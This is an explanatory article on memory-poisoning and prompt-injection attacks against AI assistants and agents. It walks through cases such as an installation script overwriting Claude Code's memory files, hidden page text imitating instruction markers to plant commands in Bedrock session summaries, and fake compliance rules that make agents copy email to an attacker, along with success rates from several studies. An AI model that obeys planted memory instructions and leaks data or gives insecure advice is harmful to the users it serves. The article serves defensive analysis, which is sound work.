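LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't verify the flaw from its announcement. *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Underhill, 2025) explains the finding but doesn't test it. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, and neither account mentions a fix. If the finding is accurate, OpenAI could block this route completely. Web developers routinely prevent forged requests by requiring each one to include a secret value that other sites can't read, but prompt injection has no equivalent remedy.

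Cisco found another direct route in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and made it public by April 2026. Claude Code keeps its memory in text files on the user's computer, and the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. Software packages can run a script during installation, and Cisco prepared one that overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The user had only asked Claude to set up some downloaded code and agreed when it offered to install the packages. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret key, Claude recommended putting it directly in the project's source code and gave no warning.

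The same script changed the user's command-line settings so that every launch of Claude Code turned on automatic memory, even if the user had disabled it. A setting on the user's computer therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can already run programs there.

Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt. This gives a poisoned file less authority over the model but doesn't stop a script from editing it. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user of the machine as fully trusted, that scripts running as that user may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This position is partly reasonable, since a hostile script with those permissions could do plenty of damage without touching the memory. However, few people who know to look for malware would think to check an agent's notes about their project.

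### Automatic session summaries

In the Rehberger and Radware cases, something in the conversation had to trigger the write to memory, and ChatGPT and Gemini displayed a notice when it happened. Other systems automatically save a summary of every session. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, attacked this process in a travel chatbot it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers.

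At the end of each session, a language model summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions from the record of the conversation. As in the restaurant booking, this record includes the text of any web page the agent opened. Amazon's default template included an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation. The software stores the summary, for up to 365 days if the developer chooses, and adds it to the agent's instructions in later sessions.

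The researchers hid text in a page for the summarising model to read. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from that model's instructions, so the model processed part of the page as instructions. The victim gave the chatbot a link to the page and got a normal answer, because the hidden text was unrelated to the question and targeted the later summarising step. When the session ended, the summary included the attacker's instruction under an invented topic heading.

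When the victim came back several days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking correctly. It also requested a web address that contained the booking details, without telling the victim. The software had placed the summary among the system instructions, which made the agent more likely to obey the planted text.

Unit 42 ran this test with Amazon's optional protections turned off and states that it did not find a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that its filter for prompt attacks is effective. Unit 42 agrees that the filter, together with a default check on user input, can mitigate this attack, so the result applies mainly to developers who leave these features off. The test showed that a summary can carry an instruction from a web page into memory while the visible conversation looks normal. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a competing filter, but that hardly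 affects this finding.

ChatGPT's dreaming process is automatic in the same way. Unit 42 didn't test it, and OpenAI may filter what goes in. But if an injected instruction got through, the user would see no suspicious reply and might not find the instruction in the memory summary, which is incomplete.

### Use outside demonstrations

In all of these cases, researchers attacked their own test accounts or agents. The best evidence of attempts on real users comes from Microsoft (2026), and marketers made those attempts.

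Some websites have a button to summarise the page with AI. The button is a link that opens an assistant with a request already filled in, a feature that Tenable had also exploited in ChatGPT. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a defence that only checks web pages for instructions would miss it.

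Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. They worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products. Free tools produce these links, and the tools' makers market them as a way for a website to build a presence in AI memory.

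These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The count may also be too low, since it covered only links in emails and most such buttons are on web pages.

The requests were all promotional, and Microsoft reports no theft of private data through them. They show that ordinary companies will try to write to strangers' AI memories when doing so takes little effort and might bring in customers. Microsoft also warns that, as a side effect, an assistant that has learned to trust a website may trust comments left there by anyone.

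Microsoft found no criminals behind the links it examined, and the other cases were demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that criminals don't target memory, because a delayed attack is hard to trace. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, explains that an assistant may act on a planted entry weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. By then the victim has little reason to suspect a page they once asked the assistant to read. Still, criminals may have easier options, since an injection can steal someone's emails in a single session without using memory.

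## How often memory attacks succeed in experiments

Published success rates for memory attacks range from 0 to nearly 100%. Much of the spread arises because some researchers count an attack as successful when the agent saves the attacker's text, while others require the agent to act on it later.

An attack of this kind has to get through three stages. The agent must store the text, load it into a later session and obey it there, so the overall chance of success is

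$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{loaded} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{loaded})$$

Loading combines two of the earlier conditions, that the entry survives in memory until the later session and that the read step selects it. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage, so it can be low even when the rate at one stage is very high.

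Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, provide numbers for a worked example. They hid text in documents to make an assistant remember something false about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of trials. When the user later raised a related topic, the memory system loaded the entry 92% of the time, and once it was in the context, GPT-5.5's answers reflected it in 54% of conversations:

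$$0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54 \approx 0.50$$

When the user raised an unrelated topic, the system loaded the entry only 6% of the time and GPT-5.5 never acted on it, so the calculated success rate for the whole attack is 0%. Someone could therefore accurately report the success rate of this attack on GPT-5.5 as 99.8%, 50% or 0%. The 50% is an estimate because the researchers measured the stages on separate samples, but it falls within the 41.0 to 73.9% range they calculated for the whole attack across six models when the later topic was related.

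### Attackers who only place text for an agent to read

On the open web, an attacker usually publishes a page or sends a file and has no direct access to the agent. *Hidden in Memory* tests this kind of attacker, who controls one document that the user shares with the assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory, its standing instructions or any later conversation.

Pulipaka and colleagues inserted their text into news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, in 700 combinations of document and goal. The goal was to change what the assistant believed or how it talked to the user in 500 of these combinations, and to change what an agent did in the other 200, such as by making it upload the user's exported files to an outside server. To test the later stages, the researchers placed false memories for 400 of the goals among harmless ones and started new sessions. The table shows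 the results for goals about actions when the user's later request was related to the false memory. Each figure for loading and obeying comes from about 100 sessions.

| Model | Stored | Loaded | Obeyed once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
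| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far safer than the others, almost entirely because it often refused to save the text at the first stage. It did so even in a more permissive setup, and the researchers suggest its safety training may be the reason. But once a false memory was in place, Claude still followed it in 60% of related tasks. Its caution about saving text would not have helped if the memory had been added another way, such as by the installation script that Cisco used against Claude Code.

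Success also depended heavily on the attack's wording. A cruder attack, which hid the same goals in a fake user review, got GPT-5.4 to save a false belief in 3.0% of trials. The researchers' wording, refined through repeated automated tests, raised this to 99.4%. A low success rate for a crude attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

In some products, a separate model decides what to save after the assistant answers. In these experiments, that model received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the attack first had to get its claim into the answer. Storage rates for false beliefs fell from 64.2–99.8% to 13.6–86.4%. The rates also depended heavily on which model did the saving. In a smaller comparison of five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's claim in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive, in 63.8%. The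 main experiments used Flash-Lite, so a product with a less permissive model would probably store fewer false claims.

Data theft was among the harder goals to plant. GPT-5.4 stored 26.1% of the data-theft goals, compared with 42.7% of the commercial ones, across all the attack versions and defence settings the researchers tried.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also studies an attacker who only publishes text. The team combined three open-source agent frameworks with four memory systems to make 12 agents, all running on GPT-5.4. Each agent had 1,000 harmless memories, some of which contained the correct answers to the test questions. The hostile text was one of three items that a tool returned. Over 300 tasks, the agents on average stored the attacker's claim in 76.1% of cases and acted on it in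 73.4%. Without an attack, they did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time.

Nearly every claim that got into memory therefore later worked. Zang and colleagues also report a 94.2% loading rate, but it doesn't belong in the formula because it counts any memory derived from the hostile text, including those that lost the attacker's point when the system rewrote them. Multiplying it by the storage rate gives 71.7%, which is already below the measured rate for the whole attack.

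To reach 73.4%, the attacker had to refine the text on a copy of the victim's setup. A real attacker usually wouldn't know which software a stranger's agent runs. When the researchers tested the text on agents whose framework, memory system and models all differed from that setup, it succeeded in 58–64% of cases. Success also fell when the hostile text had more competition, from 71–76% when the tool returned one item to 47–52% when it returned ten. It fell from 67–73% when the agent loaded five memories per request to 34–39% when it loaded only one.

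These rates are high for an attacker who has no contact with the agent, but the later questions all came from the subject area the attacker had planned for, such as stock recommendations. For unrelated requests, *Hidden in Memory* reports success rates of at most 1% for false beliefs and 5% for actions.

### How much harm memory adds

An injected instruction can also take effect in the session where the agent reads it, and turning memory off wouldn't prevent this. Measuring what memory adds therefore requires separating immediate success from later success, as *MemoryDojo* does. Yang and colleagues added hostile text to one tool result during the first task in a series, then let the agent continue with the rest. The main test had 93 such series, with 802 tasks in total, covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five open-source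 memory systems in turn.

Because the hostile text appeared only once, it could affect later tasks only through memory. Memory was empty when the agent first read the text, so the attack's success rate in the first task is roughly what it would be against an agent without memory. The table gives results for text that the researchers had tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Success in the first task | Series with at least one later success | Share of all later tasks affected |
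|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.1% | 9.3% |

Memory made the attack considerably more harmful with every system. Tuning the attack text for memory sometimes made it less effective at first. With Graphiti, the untuned text succeeded in the first task in 23.1% of series and the tuned text in 4.3%, but the tuned text did more damage later. Testing only one session would therefore have greatly underestimated the tuned text's harm.

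The systems differed mostly in what they loaded. Graphiti stored at least part of the tuned text every time but loaded it in only 30.6% of later tasks, while A-MEM loaded it in 93.4%. Graphiti turns what it reads into short statements about how things are related and returns those instead of the original record. In one run with the untuned text, the researchers found the text intact in Graphiti's store, but the statements Graphiti returned omitted it.

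Agents obeyed loaded text less often in *MemoryDojo* than in *Hidden in Memory*. The tuned text worked in 29 to 64% of the later tasks that loaded it, and the untuned text in only 14 to 24%. The rates are probably lower than in *Hidden in Memory* because *MemoryDojo* used whatever tasks came next in the series, while *Hidden in Memory* used requests written on a topic related to the false memory. A real user's requests are probably closer to the tasks in *MemoryDojo*.

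Starting with an empty memory also helps the attacker. In a further test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, then gave the agent a mix of tasks from all four areas. The hostile text affected none of the later tasks with Letta, which had been the worst system by that measure in the table. The highest rate was Memora's, at 5.3% of later tasks, but this corresponds to at least one success in 45.2% of series, because each series gave the text many chances to work. Daily use of an agent would give it many more, though the rate fell over time with most of the systems.

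### Instructions that an agent stores but doesn't follow

When an agent stores an instruction but never acts on it, the reason may be only that the user never asked for anything that would trigger it, not that the agent resisted. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with simulated email tools. The attacker had placed two documents in an organisation's document store, which takes more access than publishing a web page. One was a fake compliance rule requiring all outgoing email to be copied to an outside auditor.

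In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, which encouraged it to store the attacker's text. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a project status email. Leong counted an attack as successful if the agent emailed the attacker's address, and ran the test 40 times on each of four models and 10 times on each of the others.

Seven models sent the email in at least 9 of 10 runs, eleven sent it less often, and eleven never sent it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent it, even though all three usually had the attacker's address in memory. They sent almost no email at all, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied some project news and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5, and Haiku in 6.

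The attack's success seemed to depend on how the model had worded the memory. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward email. It succeeded in none of the 23 runs where memory held a warning or a request for verification, or didn't mention the address. This suggests that a model can protect its user by storing a sceptical note, but the finding is preliminary because Leong chose these models after seeing the first results and used a single new prompt.

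Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 sent the email in 1 of 10 runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all 10. A model that never sent the email in 10 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%.

Leong's corrections show that a test like this can easily give false reassurance. In an earlier version of the paper, a bug in the memory tool discarded the attacker's rule and saved only a label. GPT-5.1 sent the email in every run with the bug fixed, and in none when Leong restored the bug on the same day. An earlier test of 21 models had found no theft in 210 runs, but its document store was empty, so the models were never exposed to an attack.

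### Attackers who can query the agent or edit its memory

Some of the best-known success rates come from experiments that give the attacker more access. In MINJA, an attack Dong and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries, but the victim's agent must later use the same memory, as it might in a shared system. On older models, MINJA stored its text in memory in over 95% of attempts and succeeded in over 70%. In January 2026, critics objected that these conditions were idealised.

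*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that earlier attacks assume an agent saves whatever it receives, whereas current memory systems select facts and rewrite them. To test this, the researchers built personal, medical and financial agents, gave each 2,000 harmless memories, and asked each 100 test questions. When memory kept everything word for word, MINJA's text was always stored, but the attack succeeded on only 6 to 45% of questions. With three systems that select and rewrite facts, it succeeded on 1 to 26%.

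Zang and colleagues measured a much higher average success rate for MINJA, 48.2%, after adapting it to work through published text. Both teams tested it on the memory system Mem0, where Wang and colleagues measured 3 to 14% and Zang and colleagues 40 to 53%. Differences in the tasks and in how the text was delivered could each have contributed to the gap. Each team was also comparing MINJA with its own attack, so it had little reason to maximize MINJA's success rate. The attack from *Hidden in Memory* likewise averaged only 35.7% when Zang and colleagues ran it, and GhostWriter, another recent attack, averaged 32.0%. Success rates from different papers therefore don't reliably show which attack is more dangerous.

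Wang and colleagues' own attack needs just one message to the agent, such as a post in a workplace chat channel where everyone shares an assistant. It ties the false information to a trigger phrase. The three selective systems stored both parts in 91 to 100% of attempts, and the attack then succeeded on 77 to 95% of questions that contained the phrase. The 95% result is for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but six newer models still followed the attacker on 82 to 89% of questions in the same test.

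The attack never succeeded without the phrase. When the researchers planted the same false information without it, the systems still stored the information in 87 to 100% of attempts, but the test questions never caused them to load it. An attacker on the web would therefore need the victim's agent to read hostile text twice, once to store the false information and again to bring up the phrase, unless the victim happened to type it.

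An attacker who can edit the memory store directly skips the first stage, so $P(\text{stored})$ is 1 by assumption. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this kind of access. When Wang and colleagues delivered it through conversation instead, it succeeded on 43 to 72% of questions when memory stored everything word for word. With the selective systems, its success rate never exceeded 31% and was usually below 10%. Results that assume direct editing matter to a company worried about a compromised database or a malicious employee, but they shouldn't be used to estimate the danger of letting an agent read a web page.

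### Results with memory recall removed

None of these five studies' main experiments compares an ordinary agent with one whose memory is completely off. Leong's comes closest, with a condition that removes the recall tool, which reads stored entries, but still lets the agent save entries and see a list of their names. Across seven open-weight models whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce, the attack succeeded in 99.6% of 280 runs with the recall tool and in none without it.

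Other models, unable to read their memory, searched the organisation's document store again, found the attacker's document and followed its instructions. In Leong's tests, Mistral Large 3 sent the email in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 of 40 and GLM-5 in 13 of 40. GPT-5.1 sent it in 74 of 99 runs, and in none of 285 after Leong also removed document search.

These attacks succeeded because the agent could still find the hostile document and encountered the attack again, not because the old memory was still working. Removing recall is more likely to help if the hostile text came from a web page the agent has no reason to revisit.

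### What the studies don't measure

In all five studies, the agent is set up to read the hostile text. The risk to an actual user also depends on how often an agent comes across such text, which none of the studies measures. Microsoft's count of promotional links, described earlier, covers only attempts. If only one agent in a thousand ever read hostile text, an attack that worked 70% of the time would affect 7 in 10,000 users.

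There is also little evidence about commercial products as people use them. Researchers assembled most of the tested agents from open-source parts. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly from leaked copies of their standing instructions, and tried some attacks by hand on live services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. However, the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and checked only whether the service stored the memory, so the results confirm that the attack can work on real products but don't measure how often it does. The paper appeared in May 2026, just before OpenAI began to replace ChatGPT's memory system.

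The studies also don't measure how much private data a victim would lose. A trial counts as a success if the agent's answer or action serves the attacker's goal, which might be a biased recommendation. Even in Leong's experiment, where the goal was to steal data, an email to the attacker counted the same whether it revealed one project update or everything the agent remembered. The closest estimate is still from Gao and colleagues' experiments with medical records.

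## Switching memory off: what it prevents and what it leaves exposed

Leong removed the recall tool from agents in an experiment. OpenAI had already gone further in a commercial product, launching ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 without access to ChatGPT's memory. The accompanying safety document, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), gives one reason: attackers might use injected text to exfiltrate data from memory. OpenAI added that it might revisit the decision.

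The system card doesn't mention memory poisoning, although Rehberger had reported one such attack, SpAIware, to OpenAI more than a year earlier. An agent that neither reads nor writes memory is also protected against these attacks, whether or not they were part of OpenAI's reasoning.

### OpenAI's decision for ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products, Operator, which clicked and typed on websites in a remote browser, and deep research, which read many sources and wrote long reports. The agent could also run code in a terminal and read connected apps such as Google Drive. OpenAI thought a successful injection could do more harm than in its earlier products because the agent had so many tools at once.

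The system card lists disabling memory as one of six measures against prompt injection and says the list is incomplete. OpenAI also trained the model to ignore injected instructions and ran automated monitors and filters alongside it. The agent asked users to confirm certain actions. On sensitive sites such as email or banking, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network requests.

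Training, filters and confirmations help only if the model, the filter or the user recognises that something is wrong. Disabling memory protects data from earlier sessions even when all three miss the attack, because the agent does not have that data to leak.

OpenAI tested the trained model without the other measures. The table shows how often it resisted the attacks, alongside Operator's results where OpenAI gave them.

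| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring injected instructions, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Ignoring injected instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Not leaking data already in the context, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Not fetching and leaking data, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The third row is the most relevant to memory, because an attack that stole ChatGPT's saved memories would have resembled this test. The model failed it 22% of the time, which was slightly worse than the o3 version of Operator, even though the model was better at ignoring injected instructions in general.

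These failure rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The visual browser tests used scenarios from red teaming, in which people look for attacks that work, and the monitors and confirmations would have stopped some of those attacks. The scores are still a reason to keep private data out of the context. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the agent with memory on and off, so nobody outside the company can tell from the scores how much disabling memory helped.

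A defense that blocks 99.5% of attacks can still fail against a motivated attacker, who, as Willison points out, will keep looking for whatever gets through. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 22% failure rate, three attempts are enough for a better than even chance. More attempts don't help an attacker steal from memory that the agent can't read.

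### Four ways to switch memory off

A product can stop memory reads, stop memory writes, stop both, or delete what it has already stored. In the notation used earlier, stopping reads makes $c_t$ empty in every session, and stopping writes keeps $M_t$ equal to $M_{t-1}$. Deletion empties $M_t$ once, but later sessions can fill it again.

| Action | Theft of remembered data | New poisoning | Entries already planted |
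|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reads | Prevented | Text can still get in, but can't act until reads resume | Inactive until reads resume |
| Stop writes | Still possible for everything already stored | Prevented | Still active |
| Stop both | Prevented | Prevented | Inactive until reads resume |
| Delete what is stored | Prevented for the deleted data only | Still possible | Removed, if the deletion is complete |

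Turning off only memory reads protects the user while the setting is in place, but the agent still writes to memory. If it saves an attacker's text during that time, the text can take effect when the user turns reads back on, perhaps months later.

Blocking new writes to memory but still allowing reads is a weak response to an attack that has already happened. In Radware's ZombieAgent demonstration, ChatGPT had two planted tasks in its memory. Blocking writes would have stopped it from saving more sensitive information, which was one of the tasks, but it would still have loaded the other task and opened the attacker's email.

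Deletion removes planted entries, but it's best to stop memory reads and writes first. Otherwise, an agent still following a planted instruction could save it again while the user is deleting entries.

Whichever action a product takes, it has to cover every route into and out of memory. An agent may receive a summary at the start of a session, search old conversations with a tool, and keep note files. If the product removes the summary but leaves the search tool, an injection could still get the agent to search for the user's medical history, though this would take an extra step.

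### What ChatGPT's memory settings do

OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT neither creates nor uses memories while its main memory switch is off. According to the current help page, OpenAI still makes limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, separately from this setting.

Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats. If the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. Suppose a poisoning attack plants a false memory through a hostile document, and the user deletes the memory and turns memory off for a month. The conversation about the document is still in his history, so once he turns memory back on, ChatGPT could in principle save the same false memory again. OpenAI doesn't say whether it filters out injected text when it creates memories from past chats.

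To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from every source that contains it. OpenAI lists these sources as the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. If the fact came from a hostile email, the user would therefore also have to delete the email or disconnect the email account. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

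Several of the narrower controls do less than a user might assume:

- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place.
- Turning off "Reference chat history" schedules the information learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but saved memories stay.
- "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and stops memory, but leaves the past chats.

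Telling an agent "Don't mention this again" is useful for someone who is tired of hearing about an old injury. It shouldn't count as protection against theft, because the information still exists and an attacker has no reason to respect the user's preference.

#### Temporary chats

Temporary chats in ChatGPT never write to memory. On 27 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT began letting users choose whether a temporary chat can access their memories, custom instructions and plugins (packages that connect ChatGPT to outside apps or teach it particular tasks). Access is off by default, and users can't change their choice once the chat has begun.

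A temporary chat prevents hostile text from writing to memory, whether personalisation is on or off. If personalisation is on, however, an injection can still steal what the chat has loaded. Turning it off also prevents an injection from reading memory. Someone who picks a temporary chat because it sounds private could easily miss this difference.

Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT may then use to personalise later answers. If the chat included a web page with injected text, saving it could give that text a route into memory. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 to hide selected conversations from the chat history, carry a similar risk. They can read regular memory, and new messages in them don't affect other chats while the lock is on, but the whole conversation may feed into memory once the user permanently unlocks it.

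Custom instructions, the standing guidance users write for ChatGPT, are separate from memory. A person who has described a health condition in them should start a temporary chat without personalisation if the condition isn't relevant to the task.

#### Memory in workplaces

A workspace owner can control whether memory is available across the whole workspace, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business version)*.

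In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise accounts with what OpenAI calls a Regulated Workspace, OpenAI keeps the newer memory that draws on past chats off by default until an administrator makes it available. This default doesn't include the older list of saved memories, which is a separate system. The help page for the newer memory doesn't mention prompt injection. OpenAI warns there that its business associate agreement doesn't cover the feature, and tells users not to enter protected health information when using it. US health privacy law requires a hospital to have such an agreement with a company that handles patient data on its behalf. The default is therefore little evidence of how dangerous OpenAI considers memory to be.

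### What an attacker can still reach

With memory off, an injection can still steal anything the user types, uploads or lets the agent open during the session. Users will often have to type in facts that memory would have supplied. For example, a woman with coeliac disease has to tell her agent that she needs a gluten-free restaurant, which puts her condition in the same context as the restaurants' websites. Turning memory off helps her more in unrelated sessions, such as one about car insurance, because they no longer contain her diagnosis.

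Connected accounts usually hold far more data than memory does. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and arrange a group dinner. While researching restaurants, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to a hostile site. The attack doesn't involve memory, so switching memory off wouldn't affect it.

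ChatGPT agent also kept some information between sessions after OpenAI had disabled memory. Its browser retained cookies, so a user who signed in to a website might still be signed in days later, when the agent was working on something else. Such a cookie can give the agent access to all of the user's emails, even though it doesn't contain them. OpenAI advised users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions and to enable only the apps a task needed.

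The agent would have had to fetch data behind a login before leaking it, and it scored lowest, 67%, at resisting attacks of this kind. Comparing this directly with the 78% for data already in the context is risky because the two tests used different attacks. Still, the scores are no evidence that data behind a login was safer than the memories OpenAI had removed.

Some of the other measures protected this data. The agent asked for confirmation before at least 99.9% of the most serious actions that OpenAI tested, which were changing who could access a document, sending high-stakes messages and making payments. It asked before 91% of relevant actions overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. But confirmations were meant for actions that change something in the world, such as buying a product or sending an email. Opening a web page doesn't obviously qualify, even though its address can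 carry stolen text. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode addresses that gap more directly by restricting where data can go.

Users could also schedule ChatGPT agent to repeat a task every day, week or month. If the agent visited a page containing an injection as part of a weekly task, it would read the injection again each week without remembering anything, as Leong's agents did when they searched the document store again.

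### Estimating how many sessions an injection affects

A rough calculation shows why memory writes matter. Suppose a user has $N$ sessions with an agent, and each has probability $q$ of containing a successful injection. Without memory, an injection affects only the session in which the agent reads it, so the expected number of affected sessions is $qN$.

With memory on, the agent stores the injected instruction with probability $s$. The instruction then has a probability $r$ of taking effect in each of the $D$ sessions before somebody removes it. Each successful injection therefore adds an average of $srD$ affected sessions:

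$$E \approx qN(1 + srD)$$

Take 300 sessions, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful injection in each, a 50% chance of storage, a 60% chance of a later effect, and 50 sessions before removal. These values are only for illustration:

$$0.001 \times 300 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 50) = 0.3 \times 16 = 4.8$$

Without memory writes, the expected number of affected sessions is 0.3. Writes increase it sixteenfold, but the harm isn't evenly spread. About 74% of users would have no successful injections in 300 sessions. Of the successful injections, half would affect one session and the other half an average of 31.

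Stopping reads also lowers the result to 0.3 while the setting lasts, because a stored instruction has no effect if the agent never loads it. Stopping only writes leaves an entry that is already in memory active. With the same values, that entry would affect about 30 of the next 50 sessions.

The weakest assumption is that $r$ stays the same whatever the user asks. Pulipaka and colleagues' overall rate for false beliefs was at most 1% for unrelated requests. Replacing the product $sr$ with 0.01 lowers the estimate from 4.8 to 0.45. Using the 5.3% that Yang and colleagues measured for the worst system when memory already held harmless conversations gives about 1.1. Memory still makes the attack worse in both cases, but by much less.

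Other simplifications make the estimate too low. It counts only injections that succeed immediately, so it would miss most of the harm from the text that Yang and colleagues tuned for Graphiti, which affected about 71 later tasks for every 4 first tasks. It also assumes that someone removes the entry after 50 sessions. If nobody did, about 150 sessions would remain after an average injection, and the estimate would rise to nearly 14.

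The formula also doesn't account for overlapping injections or those followed by fewer than 50 sessions. Because $q$ is so small, these omissions make little difference to the comparison.

The amount of data lost in each session needs a separate calculation. If $L_c$ is the expected loss from the current conversation and accounts, and $L_m$ is the expected loss from memory, then injections that act immediately cause an expected loss of about $qN(L_c + L_m)$. Switching off memory reads removes $L_m$. For the man booking a flight to Lisbon, $L_m$ makes up most of the potential loss. If he has also connected his email account, $L_c$ could be much larger than $L_m$, and turning memory off would remove only a small part of the potential loss.

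Nobody has published a good value of $q$ for ordinary users. Because $q$ multiplies every term, the estimate is more useful for comparing settings than for predicting how many people will suffer an attack.

### What replaced ChatGPT agent

There is no sign that OpenAI ever turned memory on in ChatGPT agent. The product's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have only two entries, one for the launch and one for its extension to Enterprise and Edu plans that August, and neither mentions memory. OpenAI withdrew the agent in 2026 and directed its users to ChatGPT Work.

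ChatGPT Work launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can keep working on a project for hours. For websites, the agent uses OpenAI's "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer.

ChatGPT Work appears to read memory. OpenAI's help pages for Work and the cloud browser don't address the question directly, so the best evidence is Shlok's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026). Shlok, who writes about AI memory systems and doesn't work for OpenAI, reconstructed the design by examining the product for several days about three weeks after its release. He reports that ChatGPT supplies a profile of the user and a short summary of recent tasks and files when a task begins. If the agent needs more, it can call a tool named Personal Context, which searches the user's earlier conversations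 and returns relevant excerpts. OpenAI may have changed the design since.

In Work, the agent can read the profile but can't write to it directly. ChatGPT maintains the profile in the background, and Shlok suspects that OpenAI set it up this way partly as a safeguard. This should make poisoning harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Shlok doesn't establish whether the background process learns from conversations in Work. If it does, hostile text could enter the profile that way, as it did with Unit 42's automatic summaries.

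OpenAI's concern in 2025 was that an injection could read from memory. If Shlok's account is right, an injection in Work can again try to steal remembered facts, and other defences have to stop it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its release notes or help pages why it now considers this acceptable. Better resistance to injection may be part of the reason, but the 2025 scores are for an older model, so they can't show whether it is.

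At least one of OpenAI's current agents has memory. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer and with whatever apps the user connects. A month later it let some users text their dot, and said that the texts share the same memory and plugins as the dot in the ChatGPT app. Work isn't available in projects with project-only memory, a setting that keeps a project's context separate from everything else, so users can't combine Work with that protection.

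The cloud browser preserves access to accounts, much as ChatGPT agent's browser did. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires, and Shlok found that a new task was still signed in to his Google account from an earlier one. The user enters a password through a secure form that the model can't see, and by default ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. These controls protect the password and let the user refuse a suspicious site, but they don't help if the injection is on a site the user has already approved.

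Files are another way for information to outlast a task. *ChatGPT Work*, a university guide from Chico State, says that Work keeps files across sessions. Shlok found that each task normally stays in its own working folder, but an agent would find and change files in other tasks' folders when he explicitly told it to. He didn't test whether an injected instruction could make it do the same. If it could, an attacker could leave text for a later task without using memory.

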